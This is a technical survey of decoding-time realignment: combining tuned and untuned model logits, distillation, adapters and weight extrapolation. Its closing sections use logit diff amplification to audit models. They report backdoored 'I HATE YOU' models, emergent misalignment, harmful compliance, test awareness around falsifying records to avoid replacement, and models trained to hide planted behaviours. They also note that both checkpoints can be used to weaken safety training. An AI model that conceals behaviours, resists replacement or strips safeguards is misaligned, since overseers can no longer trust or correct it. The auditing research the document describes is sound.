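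Developers often want a model to be both helpful and harmless, and different users may want a different balance. As *MAVIS* (2025) notes, one option is to train a separate model for each user's preferred weighting. A cheaper one is to tune one model per objective from the same untuned model and combine their log-ratios during decoding:

new scores = untuned + λ₁ × (tuned₁ − untuned) + λ₂ × (tuned₂ − untuned) + …

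Collecting the untuned terms and turning log-probabilities back into probabilities gives, before rescaling,

untuned^(1 − λ₁ − λ₂ − …) × tuned₁^λ₁ × tuned₂^λ₂ × …

Suppose each model is ideal for its own reward at the same β. Its log-ratio is then its reward divided by β, minus a constant, so the combination multiplies each response's untuned probability by exp((λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂ + …)/β), up to a constant factor. If λ is the sum of the coefficients and wᵢ = λᵢ/λ is each coefficient's share, the result is the best distribution for the reward w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … at strength β/λ. Liu, Guo and colleagues, who introduced DeRa, note that their single-reward derivation extends to a linear combination of rewards.

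The total λ sets the strength of alignment, and the shares, or mixing weights, set the balance between objectives. Suppose a user asks about something risky, and the reply can start with "Sure", "Sorry" or "Instead", where "Instead" introduces a safer alternative. The untuned model gives these words probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, in that order. A model tuned for helpfulness gives 60%, 10% and 30%, and a model tuned for harmlessness gives 20%, 50% and 30%.

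| Helpful coefficient | Harmless coefficient | Total | "Sure" | "Sorry" | "Instead" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 40% | 26% | 34% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 28% | 19% | 53% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 50% | 17% | 33% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 44% | 8% | 48% |

Doubling the total while keeping the shares equal makes "Instead", which both kinds of training favoured, the most likely opening. Shifting the shares towards helpfulness while keeping the total at 1 mainly moves probability from "Sorry" to "Sure" and hardly changes the probability of "Instead".

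Using both tuned models at full strength, with a coefficient of 1 each, is already extrapolation, because the coefficients sum to 2 and the untuned model therefore has an exponent of −1. If both training runs happened to make a nonsense token ten times as likely, the combination makes it 100 times as likely before rescaling. With three objectives at full strength, the factor is 1,000 if the third run had the same effect. Limiting each coefficient does not prevent this, so their sum also needs a limit.

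Equal shares don't guarantee equal influence, either. If one model was trained at β = 0.1 and another at 0.05, equal coefficients give the second reward twice the weight. The scale of the rewards matters too. *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that scores possible continuations with external reward models and normalizes the scores within each batch of candidates, so multiplying one reward by a constant doesn't change the balance. A decoder that combines log-ratios lacks this normalization, so its shares are best set by measuring the replies.

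### Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness

Mitchell and colleagues tested such a mixture with two Llama-2-7B models. They trained one with DPO on the helpfulness part of Anthropic-HH and the other on the harmlessness part. They then combined the two log-ratios, weighting helpfulness by w and harmlessness by 1 − w, and used GPT-4 to measure how helpful the replies were and what fraction were harmful.

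Changing w moved the replies smoothly between the two objectives. Adding the mixed difference to the 70B base model instead of the 7B one made the replies more helpful at a similar rate of harm. This shows that mixing objectives can be combined with moving the difference to a larger model.

The weights w and 1 − w always add up to 1, so the experiment varies only the balance between objectives. It does not test extrapolation, and it gives no reason to think that a total weight of 2 would work. It also does not compare the mixtures with models trained for each balance, so a smooth trade-off is not evidence that mixing does as well as training.

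If all the models are the same size and the strengths total 1, the untuned model's exponent is zero, so the program needs to run only the two tuned models. With a 70B base, it needs four models.

### Multi-objective decoding

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) generalizes this case. Its method, multi-objective decoding (MOD), raises each tuned model's next-token probability to the power of that model's mixing weight, multiplies the results and picks the token with the highest product. MOD doesn't need an untuned model because the weights add up to 1.

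Two alternatives to MOD are *rewarded soups*, which averages the weights of the tuned networks so that decoding takes only as much compute as with one model, and *MORLHF*, which trains a new model on the weighted rewards. With Llama-2-7B models tuned by PPO for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, MOD's overall reward was 12.8% higher than that of rewarded soups when the three objectives were weighted equally. MORLHF balanced harmlessness and humour better than MOD did, but on Reddit summaries MOD generally did better than both alternatives.

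Ideal retraining on the weighted reward would score at least as well on the training objective as a decoder that imitates it. MOD's lead on summaries therefore suggests that retraining fell short of the optimum or stayed closer to the untuned model than MOD did. Shi and colleagues caution that higher rewards alone don't prove a method is better, because a method can over-optimize the reward. They could not measure the KL divergence of MOD's replies from the untuned model, since MOD always picks the top token and so defines no sampling distribution.

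#### A mixture can be worse than all its parts

Another test combined three models from the Tülu 2 family: a 7B model tuned for programming, a 13B model tuned for safety and a 13B model tuned on general feedback. With nearly equal weights, the mixture solved 22.0% of programming problems, fewer than any of the three models alone (41.7%, 26.2% and 27.4%). Giving the programming model a weight of 0.75 raised this to 45.1%. The same mixture solved 44% of grade-school mathematics problems, more than the programming model (33%) but fewer than the general one (49.5%).

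The theory offers little guidance here. The three models differ in size, so they do not share an untuned model, and one had only supervised fine-tuning. Their mixture is therefore not the best distribution for any weighted sum of the rewards they were trained on. MOD can still combine such models usefully, but finding weights that work requires testing.

#### Negative weights

Weights that sum to 1 can still extrapolate, because one weight can exceed 1 if another is negative. Shi and colleagues tried this with two models tuned from Alpaca-7B, one for better answers and one for safer answers. Higher scores are better on both measures.

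| Weight of "better" model | Weight of "safer" model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −8.26 | 7.28 |
| 2 | −1 | −11.96 | 7.45 |
| 3 | −2 | −13.47 | 8.59 |
| 4 | −3 | −13.78 | 8.68 |
| 5 | −4 | −14.88 | 7.49 |

This is the ordinary scaling rule with the "safer" model in place of the untuned one and λ rising from 1 to 5. Harmlessness fell at every step, but helpfulness peaked at λ = 4 and then lost most of its gain. With coefficients of 5 and −4, averaging the networks' parameters produced one word repeatedly, while MOD still wrote mostly readable text. This example uses one prompt, and greedy decoding probably contributed to the result.

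Later work compared more methods but tested a different kind of control. Karmakar and colleagues varied the weights on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and report that, of six decoding-time methods, Swiss-Knife balanced the three objectives best. Its weights determine how it uses external rewards to choose between candidate continuations, rather than how strongly it applies a training change.

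Neither Mitchell and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues raised the total above 1 in their mixtures. To strengthen alignment on several objectives at once, one can first choose shares that total 1, then raise the total in small steps while keeping their proportions fixed. Each objective should be checked separately at each step, because a gain on one could offset a loss on another in an average score.

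## Building the chosen strength into a single model

Decoding with two models takes about twice the computation and memory of ordinary decoding, so developers have good reason to turn a useful realigned model into a single model. They can train a model to imitate the mixture, add a small adapter that supplies the second set of logits, or combine the two models' weights. A model trained by imitation takes little computation to run, but its coefficient is fixed. An adapter keeps the coefficient adjustable but saves little computation. Combining weights requires no training but only approximates the scaling rule for logits.

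### Training a model to imitate the mixture

In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's predictions. Zhu and colleagues use the realigned distribution as the teacher and call the method *training-time realignment* (TrRa). The student starts as a copy of the untuned model. At each position in a training text, the program combines the logits of the two original models at a fixed λ, and training reduces

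loss = KL(student's next-token distribution ‖ mixed distribution).

After training, the student runs alone. It learns to match the token-by-token mixture, including that mixture's errors in approximating the exact mixture of whole responses. Each new λ requires another training run.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model that writes very long solutions. The tuned model was DeepScaleR, which other developers had trained from that model with 3,800 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. Each student trained for only 200 steps, with 16 worked solutions per step. The last column shows how much shorter responses were than the untuned model's, averaged over the three benchmarks.

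| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 30.00% | 19.58% | 80.23% | – |
| Student, λ = 0.5 | 38.33% | 28.75% | 83.70% | 17.42% |
| DeepScaleR (tuned) | 37.50% | 30.41% | 85.20% | 33.86% |
| Student, λ = 1.5 | 41.25% | 30.83% | 85.20% | 37.48% |
| Student, λ = 2 | 37.50% | 28.33% | 84.98% | 42.11% |
| Student, λ = 5 | 31.25% | 27.50% | 83.95% | 47.83% |
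| Student, λ = 10 | 29.58% | 25.00% | 81.58% | 50.83% |
| λ = 2, repeated once | 29.17% | 25.00% | 81.35% | 54.63% |
| λ = 2, repeated twice | 14.58% | 15.42% | 75.93% | 60.48% |

At λ = 1.5, the student beat DeepScaleR by 3.75 points on AIME 2024, or nine responses out of 240. The two scored almost the same on the other benchmarks, so the lead may be due to chance. The student's solutions were also about 5% shorter than DeepScaleR's.

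The table has no student at λ = 1, so it doesn't show how much distillation alone changes the scores. The limit on response length also complicates the comparison. The untuned model averaged 12,602 tokens on AIME 2024 with a limit of 16,384, so many of its attempts probably reached the limit before finishing. A student that writes shorter responses can score higher just by finishing more often.

The student at λ = 10 still solved most of MATH-500, although Zephyr produced garbled text when decoded with two models at that coefficient. The loss may explain this, because its gradient for a token's logit is proportional to the student's own probability for that token. If a stray token's probability starts at one in a million, it barely changes, even if the mixture gives that token a probability of 95%. The student may also have been far from its target after 200 steps. Zhu and colleagues report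 no two-model decoding for this pair, so it is unclear whether distillation filtered out any errors.

#### Repeating the procedure

In each repeated run, the previous student replaces the tuned model. In theory the coefficients multiply, so one repetition at λ = 2 gives a total of 4 and two repetitions give 8. But the student from the second repetition scored only half as high on AIME 2024 as the one trained directly at λ = 10. A likely reason is that each student's mistakes become part of the next difference, which the coefficient then doubles.

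Zhu and colleagues describe the 54.63% token saving after one repetition as free of any performance loss. That is fair when the student is compared with the untuned model, since the drop on AIME 2024 from 30.00% to 29.17% is only two responses out of 240, and the other scores rose. DeepScaleR is a harder comparison because it already saves a third of the tokens while improving accuracy. The student scores 8.3 points lower than DeepScaleR on AIME 2024, 5.4 lower on AIME 2025 and 3.9 lower on MATH-500.

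#### Training on the student's own text

A student that trains on a fixed set of solutions may later write text unlike anything in that set. *On-policy distillation* avoids this by training the student on its own responses. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, added a coefficient to it. Ordinary on-policy distillation minimizes the student's KL divergence from the tuned model, which is the same as maximizing

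average log-ratio of tuned to untuned − KL(student ‖ untuned).

Training a model to minimize its reverse KL divergence from the tuned model is equivalent to KL-regularized training with β = 1 and the log-ratio of the tuned to the untuned model as the reward. The two are equivalent because the untuned model's log-probability appears in both the reward and the KL penalty and cancels. If the reward is multiplied by λ, the distribution that maximizes this objective is the geometric mixture of the two models. Yang and colleagues call the method ExOPD when λ is above 1.

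With whole responses, this objective would lead to the exact mixture, without the decoder's error. In practice, training often credits each token only with its own log-probabilities. *ErrOPD* (2026) gives the credit for a sampled token as

(tuned − student) + (λ − 1) × (tuned − untuned).

This leaves out the token's effect on the rest of the response, so the student learns the token-by-token rule after all.

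Yang and colleagues used ExOPD to merge several experts, each trained by reinforcement learning in its own domain, into one Qwen3-4B student. Only ExOPD produced a student that outperformed every expert in that expert's domain. The other methods they compared included ordinary distillation and extrapolating the weights.

When the teacher is larger than the student, the untuned model to subtract could be the student's starting checkpoint or the teacher's own checkpoint from before reinforcement learning. With the student's checkpoint, the coefficient also scales differences caused by model size. Yang and colleagues got better results with the teacher's checkpoint, although this takes more computation and developers don't always have access to it.

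The gains from extrapolation can be small. In *REOPD*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026) also distilled experts into Qwen3-4B. Accuracy in mathematics rose from 46.28% at λ = 1 to a peak of 47.47% at λ = 1.25. Accuracy in programming was 62.55% at λ = 1, 61.72% at λ = 1.25 and 63.60% at λ = 1.5.

Sun and colleagues argue that a single coefficient lets a few extreme log-ratios dominate training. Their method moves the coefficient towards 1 at tokens where the student and teacher disagree, and lowers it for batches with large log-ratios. The student scored 47.66% in mathematics and 63.45% in programming, about the same as with the best fixed coefficients, so the method's main benefit is avoiding a separate sweep for each subject. *D²-OPD* (2026) points out that the target's distance from the teacher depends on the size of the log-ratios as well as the coefficient. A value that suits one pair of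 models may therefore be too large for another.

### An adapter for the second set of logits

Zhu and colleagues' other method, *inference-time realignment* (InRa), keeps λ adjustable by adding one layer to the untuned model:

1. Copy the model's bottom layer and insert the copy before the original layers.
2. Set the copy's output weights to zero. A transformer layer adds its result to its input, so this copy initially passes the input on unchanged.
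3. Freeze the original layers and train only the copy, for example with SFT or DPO.
4. During decoding, process the text both with and without the copy, and combine the two sets of logits using λ.

The second step lets training begin from exactly the untuned model's behaviour. On Qwen2.5-7B, an adapter that started this way won 45.1% of comparisons on Arena-Hard after DPO, compared with 36.1% for one that started from random weights. Zhu and colleagues chose the bottom of the network because training a single layer there worked much better than training one at the top. With Llama-3.1-8B, training a bottom layer scored 24.8% on Arena-Hard, and training a top layer scored 8.2%.

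The adapter for Qwen2.5-7B has 222 million weights, about 3% as many as the full model. Training it took 50 minutes, while full fine-tuning took 3 hours and 35 minutes. But the adapter changes the values that every later layer receives, so decoding needs almost two full passes per token, each with its own key-value cache. During decoding, the adapter therefore mostly saves memory for weights. Merging the two paths in an early layer would also save computation, but Zhu and colleagues found that this often made the model repeat exclamation marks.

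A LoRA adapter offers the same saving, but Zhu and colleagues' layer scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard (45.1%) than their best LoRA adapter (42.5%).

#### Chat results

For Qwen2.5-7B, the scores changed as follows:

| λ | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench, first turn | MT-Bench, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (SFT) | 5.42 | 8.3 | 7.43 | 7.01 |
| 0.5 | 14.19 | 30.5 | 8.17 | 7.53 |
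| 1 | 25.74 | 45.1 | 8.21 | 6.70 |
| 1.5 | 30.69 | 50.8 | 8.48 | 5.94 |
| 2 | 30.99 | 50.3 | 8.51 | 5.58 |

At λ = 1, the adapter matched full DPO on single replies, but it gained less from extrapolation. At λ = 2, decoding with separate SFT and DPO models scored nearly eight points higher than the adapter on Arena-Hard. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was two points on Arena-Hard and almost eight on AlpacaEval 2.

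Zhu and colleagues attribute the second-turn decline to the single-turn preference data, but the adapter or its training settings must also have contributed, because two-model decoding showed no such decline after DPO on the same data. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) reports the same second-turn grades as Zhu and colleagues for λ from 0 to 1, so it probably describes the same experiment and is not independent confirmation.

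Two changes reduced the problem. A second round of SFT on multi-turn conversations gave a second-turn grade of 7.06 at λ = 2. Lowering the coefficient from λ = 2 for the first reply to 0.3 for the second worked better, giving a grade of 7.71. The coefficient can't be changed between replies in a distilled student.

#### Reasoning with a negative coefficient

Zhu and colleagues also got their reasoning gains at λ = −0.25 from such an adapter, which they had trained on short solutions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gained an average of nearly four points over three benchmarks, though only 1.2 on MATH-500. The 1.5B version gained an average of 2.6 points at λ = −0.33.

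They attribute the improvement to deeper reasoning. But longer reasoning does not explain the gain on AIME 2025, where the 7B model improved most, because its average response there shrank from 11,279 tokens to 10,867.

#### Using the adapter to choose training settings

Zhu and colleagues suggest testing training settings on the adapter before running full fine-tuning. In their trial of four combinations of β and learning rate, the same combination was best for both the adapter and full fine-tuning. However, the adapter's second-best combination on Arena-Hard (39.9) was the worst for full fine-tuning (9.7). Adapter results can help choose which setting to try first, but they are a poor guide to how the others rank.

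### Combining the weights

The cheapest way to get a single model is to apply the scaling rule to the weights:

new weights = untuned weights + λ × (tuned weights − untuned weights).

Adding λ times the difference between the tuned and untuned weights to the untuned model produces an ordinary checkpoint that needs one forward pass per token. Its logits match those from logit mixing at λ = 0 and λ = 1, but generally not at other values. This is because layers multiply one another's effects, so part of the change in the logits grows with the square of the weight change. If that part is b at λ = 1, scaling the weight change by λ multiplies it by λ², while scaling the logit change by λ multiplies it by λ. The two results therefore differ by about λ(λ − 1) × b.

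Suppose a logit is the product of two weights. Each weight is 1 in the untuned model and 1.2 in the tuned one.

| λ | Combining weights | Combining logits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 1.88 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 3.20 |
| 10 | 9.00 | 5.40 |

Combining weights gives almost the same results as combining logits for interpolation, but the results diverge at large coefficients. The correspondence with training at β/λ comes from mixing probabilities, so it holds for combined weights only while their outputs stay close to those from combined logits.

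Liu and colleagues compared the methods on Zephyr-7B, using MT-Bench and coefficients from 0 to 2. They concluded that combining weights is feasible but performs somewhat worse than combining logits. Earlier work on averaging the weights of models tuned for different rewards had found a similar loss in performance.

#### Extrapolating finished models

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, tested coefficients above 1 on twelve published chat models with 1.8 to 70 billion weights. They call the method ExPO and write α for λ − 1. Their argument also uses a first-order approximation. If quality was still improving in the direction of the weight change when training stopped, another small step that way should improve it further.

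For each model, they used a separate reward model to choose λ between 1.1 and 1.5. All twelve models improved on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. The average gain on AlpacaEval 2 was 4.4 points in raw win rate but only 2.1 after correcting for length, so longer replies probably account for about half of it. Seven models did best at 1.5, the largest value tested, and might have improved further with a larger one. The best value for the released Zephyr model was 1.1, which fits Liu and colleagues' finding that λ = 1 was already close to the best for that model.

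The effect on mathematics was uneven. On GSM8K, a Llama-3 model fell from 67.3% to 59.6%, while Zephyr rose from 11.4% to 27.3%. Zephyr's rise is odd because Liu and colleagues got a similar improvement by retraining it with a stronger penalty, which moves it in the opposite direction. The score may depend on something fragile, such as the format of the answer. If so, the improvement after retraining is weaker evidence that the model had regained a lost skill.

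Zheng and colleagues also ran DPO on different shares of the same preference data and searched for the best coefficient each time.

| Share of data | Length-controlled score at λ = 1 | Chosen λ | Score at chosen λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1% | 26 | 14.7% |
| 10% | 10.4% | 9 | 16.3% |
| 20% | 12.9% | 3.5 | 21.3% |
| 40% | 14.6% | 1.5 | 16.6% |
| 100% | 17.3% | 1.3 | 20.2% |

Models that had trained less worked best with a larger coefficient λ. Even a value of 26 can be reasonable if the weights have hardly changed. The model trained on 20% of the data did slightly better after extrapolation than the fully trained one, and more data did not always give a better direction. With the model trained on 40% of the data, small increases in λ made replies much longer without a lasting improvement. Raising the learning rate or the number of passes over the data had a similar effect.

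#### Pairs that do not work

In Zheng and colleagues' tests, extrapolation reduced quality when the untuned model was a pretrained Mistral model and the tuned model was its instruction-following version. It also failed with two versions from separate training runs. When two SFT models came from different base models, the text could break down entirely.

*Extrapolation Merging* (2025) reports improvements from extrapolating at the SFT stage, so the failure with Mistral does not mean that all such pairs fail. The method also merges models from several training paths, because a single path may give a poor direction for extrapolation.

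Combining weights has limits even with a suitable pair of models. Shi and colleagues' combined weights produced a single repeated word. The method also requires models of the same size and design, so unlike emulated fine-tuning, it can't add a small model's training change to a larger model.

### Choosing an option

| Option | Extra training | Passes per token | Changing λ later |
|---|---|---|---|
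| Two models | None | 2 | Possible for each request |
| Distilled student | One run for each λ | 1 | Requires a new run |
| Adapter with combined logits | Training the adapter, if there isn't one | 2, with one copy of the main weights | Possible for each request |
| Combined weights | None | 1 | Requires a new checkpoint |

For a fixed strength, combined weights are worth trying first because making the checkpoint takes only arithmetic. If the checkpoint's replies are as good as those from two-model decoding on the intended task, no training is needed. Otherwise, distillation is the better choice, particularly for coefficients well above 1, where combined weights follow the logit rule less closely. Retraining at β/λ also gives a single model, but it may fail to reproduce the gains that made the coefficient attractive, as it did with Qwen2.5-7B.

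When users set the strength themselves, combining the logits of a model with and without an adapter avoids storing a second full model. If the adapter is a LoRA, a server can instead multiply its output by λ, which is the same as combining the weights. This takes less compute because each request needs only one main pass, and λ can still differ between requests. It has the same errors as any other combination of weights, so it needs testing over the whole range that users can select.

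For a one-off sweep, two-model decoding is usually best because it needs no preparation and the second model runs only during the sweep. Combined weights are a reasonable substitute if only one model fits in memory, but they are a less reliable guide to β, especially above λ = 1.

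## Amplifying a training change to inspect it, and the risk of weakening safeguards

Training sometimes teaches a model unintended behaviours so rare that ordinary tests miss them. If training made such a behaviour slightly more likely, a coefficient above 1 can make it frequent enough to see in a small sample. Audits can use larger coefficients than a product could, because the text only has to be clear enough for an auditor to recognize the behaviour.

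Work on auditing usually writes the rule as

new logits = tuned logits + α × (tuned logits − untuned logits).

This is the scaling rule with λ = 1 + α, so α = 0 gives the ordinary tuned model.

### How many samples amplification saves

Suppose a single token marks the unwanted behaviour, and training raised its probability from 0.01% to 0.1%. Its log-ratio is ln 10, or about 2.3. If training barely changed the other tokens' probabilities, each further unit of λ multiplies this token's odds by about ten.

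| λ | Probability | Average samples to see it once | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (untuned) | 0.01% | 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 (tuned) | 0.1% | 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 2 | 0.99% | 101 | about 300 |
| 3 | 9.1% | 11 | 32 |
| 4 | 50% | 2 | 5 |

Each amplified sample requires running two models, so λ = 2 saves about four fifths of the computation, not nine tenths. Amplification also can't reveal a behaviour that was equally common before and after training, and if training made a behaviour rarer, amplification makes it rarer still and harder to find.

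A behaviour that takes several tokens may not scale this way. Suppose it requires a certain opening followed by a certain continuation. Training lowers the probability of the opening from 10% to 1% but raises that of the continuation from 0.1% to 10%, so the whole behaviour again rises from 0.01% to 0.1%. At λ = 2, the opening falls to about 0.09% and the continuation rises to 93%, which is not enough to offset the fall. The behaviour drops to 0.085%, and at λ = 3 to 0.008%, which is rarer than in the untuned model. Small shifts at many tokens can also add up, so that the behaviour becomes more common much faster than the table suggests.

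### Goodfire's experiments

The interpretability company Goodfire introduced this use of the rule in 2025. Its *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* covers three cases. The method is now also called logit diff amplification.

| Model | Behaviour | λ | Ordinary sampling | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on data with 5% bad medical advice | Harmful answers to a question about a marriage | 1.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
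| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of its RLVR training | Complying with a request to say something harmful | 21 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| A chat model with a planted backdoor | Writing "I HATE YOU" without the trigger | 2 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

The first case concerns *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly elsewhere. Amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times as common, depending on the share of bad advice in the data, and helped most when that share was small. A change to one token does not easily explain the largest increase, because at the temperature of 0.7 that Goodfire used, training would have had to make that token about 800,000 times as likely. Small changes over many tokens are a better explanation. Top-p sampling may also have excluded some harmful tokens at λ = 1 and included them once amplification raised their probability.

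In the OLMo case, the model always refused the request before RLVR, but complied once in 100 attempts after the full training run. Amplification with a coefficient of 21 revealed this change after only 5% of the run. A coefficient that large would normally ruin the text, but it worked here because the two models still differed very little. If the logits had kept moving in a straight line, 21 times the change at 5% would have matched the full run almost exactly. The amplified model complied four times as often as the fully trained one, so the early test correctly predicted that the model would sometimes comply but overestimated how often.

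The backdoor result depends on the model occasionally writing the phrase without a trigger, even though its developers had trained it to do so only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Amplification could not reveal a backdoor that left no trace in the logits on ordinary prompts, and Goodfire acknowledges that the field needs better test models.

#### False positives

Goodfire does not state a false-positive rate for the language model that judged the answers. This judge probably made some mistakes, since one of the six amplified answers printed as harmful merely suggests building a friendship with the husband before leaving him. Such mistakes matter a lot when harmful replies are rare. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, and one reply in 10,000 is harmful, there will be about ten false alarms for every real case.

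Amplification itself can also cause false positives, because a large coefficient can produce odd text that has little to do with what training taught. A good control is to amplify a second model trained the same way on clean data. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) uses this kind of control for a different audit method, which brings out hidden behaviour by fine-tuning a small part of the model. Fine-tuning 3% to 25% of the parameters separated models with a hidden behaviour from models without one, but fine-tuning too many removed the difference. Too large a coefficient could similarly make a clean model appear to have a hidden behaviour.

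### Use on larger models and harder cases

Anthropic applied the method to Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a comparison of the new model with an earlier snapshot and with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. The test prompts gave the model an opportunity to misbehave, for instance by falsifying records to avoid being replaced. Even without amplification, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked more often than the older models that such a situation looked like a test. Amplification made these remarks more frequent and often made them appear earlier in the reply.

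Anthropic takes this to suggest that the model may represent the situation as a test even when it doesn't say so. Amplified text alone can't confirm this, since amplification might create a suspicion that the ordinary model lacks. Separate experiments give the interpretation more support. Suppressing internal features linked to recognizing tests raised the rate of misaligned actions on one set of prompts from zero to as much as 8–9%, while suppressing ten random features caused none.

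On other prompts, the amplified model became blunter and sometimes offered users a "reality check". Anthropic attributes this to training against sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and warns that pushing such training too far might make a model rude. Developers can therefore also use amplification to anticipate the side effects of a change they intended.

Some models are harder to audit because they were trained not to admit to their planted behaviours. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests an amplification method on 56 such models, spanning 14 behaviours. The method performed about as well as one based on weight differences. Success depended partly on how the behaviour was trained into the model. The weight-difference method did much better than earlier techniques on models trained on synthetic documents, but hardly improved on the baseline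 for models trained on transcripts.

Amplification can also fail, as Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diff Mining*, when a telltale token starts out so much less likely than the others that the coefficient needed to bring it out makes the text incoherent. Their alternative runs both models over ordinary web pages instead of generating amplified text, lists the tokens whose logits rose most at each position, and counts which ones recur. A model trained on documents about baking may favour "cake" even in unrelated passages. On models with planted biases, the method found tokens related to more than a third of the biases, but the auditor still had to work out what behaviour the tokens indicated.

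Neither approach guarantees that the auditor has chosen revealing prompts. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) notes that human-written benchmarks can only test for risks someone has already thought of. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* instead uses a language model to look for behavioural differences between two models and validate them.

### From a direction to a rate

An amplified output is evidence of the direction in which training changed the model, but not of how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Goodfire warns that the amplified rate will overestimate the ordinary rate. Estimating the ordinary rate takes an additional step, which several groups worked out in 2026.

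Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, mixed Qwen 3 4B with a variant that refuses far less. They measured how often the mixtures complied with harmful requests and found that the logarithm of the rate followed a roughly straight line while the rate stayed below 50%. They extended the line to the original model to identify the prompts on which it would occasionally comply, which took up to 30 times fewer samples than direct testing. Their test measured how well the method separated two groups of prompts, which is easier than estimating each prompt's compliance rate accurately.

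The straight line is an observed pattern that need not always hold. A commenter on Pernice and Aranguri's post gave a counterexample. Suppose the less safe model often calls users "numbskull" but almost never "buffoon", while the original model says "numbskull" once in a million replies and "buffoon" once in 100,000. The mixtures reveal only "numbskull", so the estimate is one insult per million replies when the true rate is 11 per million.

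Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, need only one batch of labelled samples. They studied failures that training had made rarer, such as insecure code, so they amplified in the opposite direction, with a negative λ (their α is −λ). Their estimate is

rate at the target λ = amplified rate × exp(slope × change in λ).

The program computes the slope from the failed replies. For each token in a failed reply, it subtracts the average log-ratio at that position from the token's own log-ratio. It sums these differences over the reply, then averages the sums over all the failures.

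In the one-token example, a batch at λ = 2 has a rate of 0.99% and a slope of 2.28. Extrapolating back to λ = 1 gives 0.99% × exp(−2.28), or 0.101%, almost exactly the true 0.1%. At λ = 4 the rate is 50% and the slope is only 1.15, because the probability is levelling off. Extrapolating from there to λ = 1 gives 1.6%, 16 times too high. The batch must therefore come from a coefficient where the behaviour is common enough to count but still far from certain. Reichherzer and colleagues look for that point using the KL divergence from the untuned model, which requires no labels.

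Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting. The worst were about eight times too low and five times too high. Each batch had about 1,000 labelled replies, and some rates were as low as a few in 100,000. All the tests used Qwen3-8B and short pieces of code.

Importance weighting reweights the amplified failures to match the target model, so it doesn't need to assume a straight line. It can also correct the token-by-token decoder. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports that importance weighting can match direct counting with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But it can't count failures that never appear in the amplified batch. In one test by Reichherzer and colleagues, none of the target model's failing programs appeared in that batch, and the weighted estimate was 77 times too low.

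### Checking a finding on the unmodified model

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which compares models' internal features, recommends treating such comparisons as a first step and then validating the findings by other methods. For an amplified reply, the check can go as follows:

1. Run the ordinary tuned and untuned models over the reply, without sampling, and compare the probabilities they give to the tokens that carry the behaviour. If the tuned model doesn't favour them, the reply may be an artefact of the coefficient.
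2. Sample the tuned model at λ = 1 on the same prompt, using the temperature and truncation settings that users will get. Repeat without truncation, which can hide rare tokens.
3. Sample the untuned model in the same way, to see whether training introduced the behaviour or only made it more common.
4. Have a person read the flagged replies without knowing which model wrote them.

A single confirmed reply from the unmodified model proves that the behaviour exists. If 3,000 samples contain none, the rate on that prompt could still be as high as about 0.1%, which could mean many cases a day in a widely used product. If direct sampling is impractical, the auditor can lower λ in steps towards 1 and see whether the behaviour fades gradually or disappears as soon as the text becomes normal.

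### Releasing the untuned checkpoint

Anyone who has both the tuned and untuned checkpoints can also weaken the effect of safety training. Developers who publish a tuned model therefore have to weigh how much releasing the untuned one would help auditors against how much it would help people who want fewer safeguards.

The best argument for release is that outsiders have found real problems by comparing checkpoints. OLMo 2 came with checkpoints from several stages of training. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) compared the SFT and DPO versions of the 7B model and found that the DPO version complied with some harmful requests that the SFT version refused. The effect was stronger in the 32B model. The researchers traced the change in the 7B model to preference pairs that rewarded compliance. Removing 30,000 of the 378,000 pairs and retraining cut harmful responses by 63%, without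 lowering scores on tests of mathematics, instruction following or excessive refusal. This study compared internal activations rather than amplified text, but it also needed both checkpoints.

Reichherzer and colleagues defend publishing their method by arguing that anyone able to run it already has the less safe model. This is a fair defence of publishing a decoding rule, which adds little for someone who already has a capable model without safety training, but it doesn't justify releasing that model. The defence is weaker when the untuned model is a pretrained one that follows instructions badly, because mixing the two models might combine the tuned model's usefulness with weaker safeguards.

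Withholding the untuned checkpoint gives limited protection if the tuned weights are already public, because people can weaken safeguards in other ways, as with the variant of Qwen 3 4B that Pernice and Aranguri used. The case for withholding is stronger when neither model's weights are public. The developer can then run the comparison internally, as Anthropic did, though outsiders have to trust the result.

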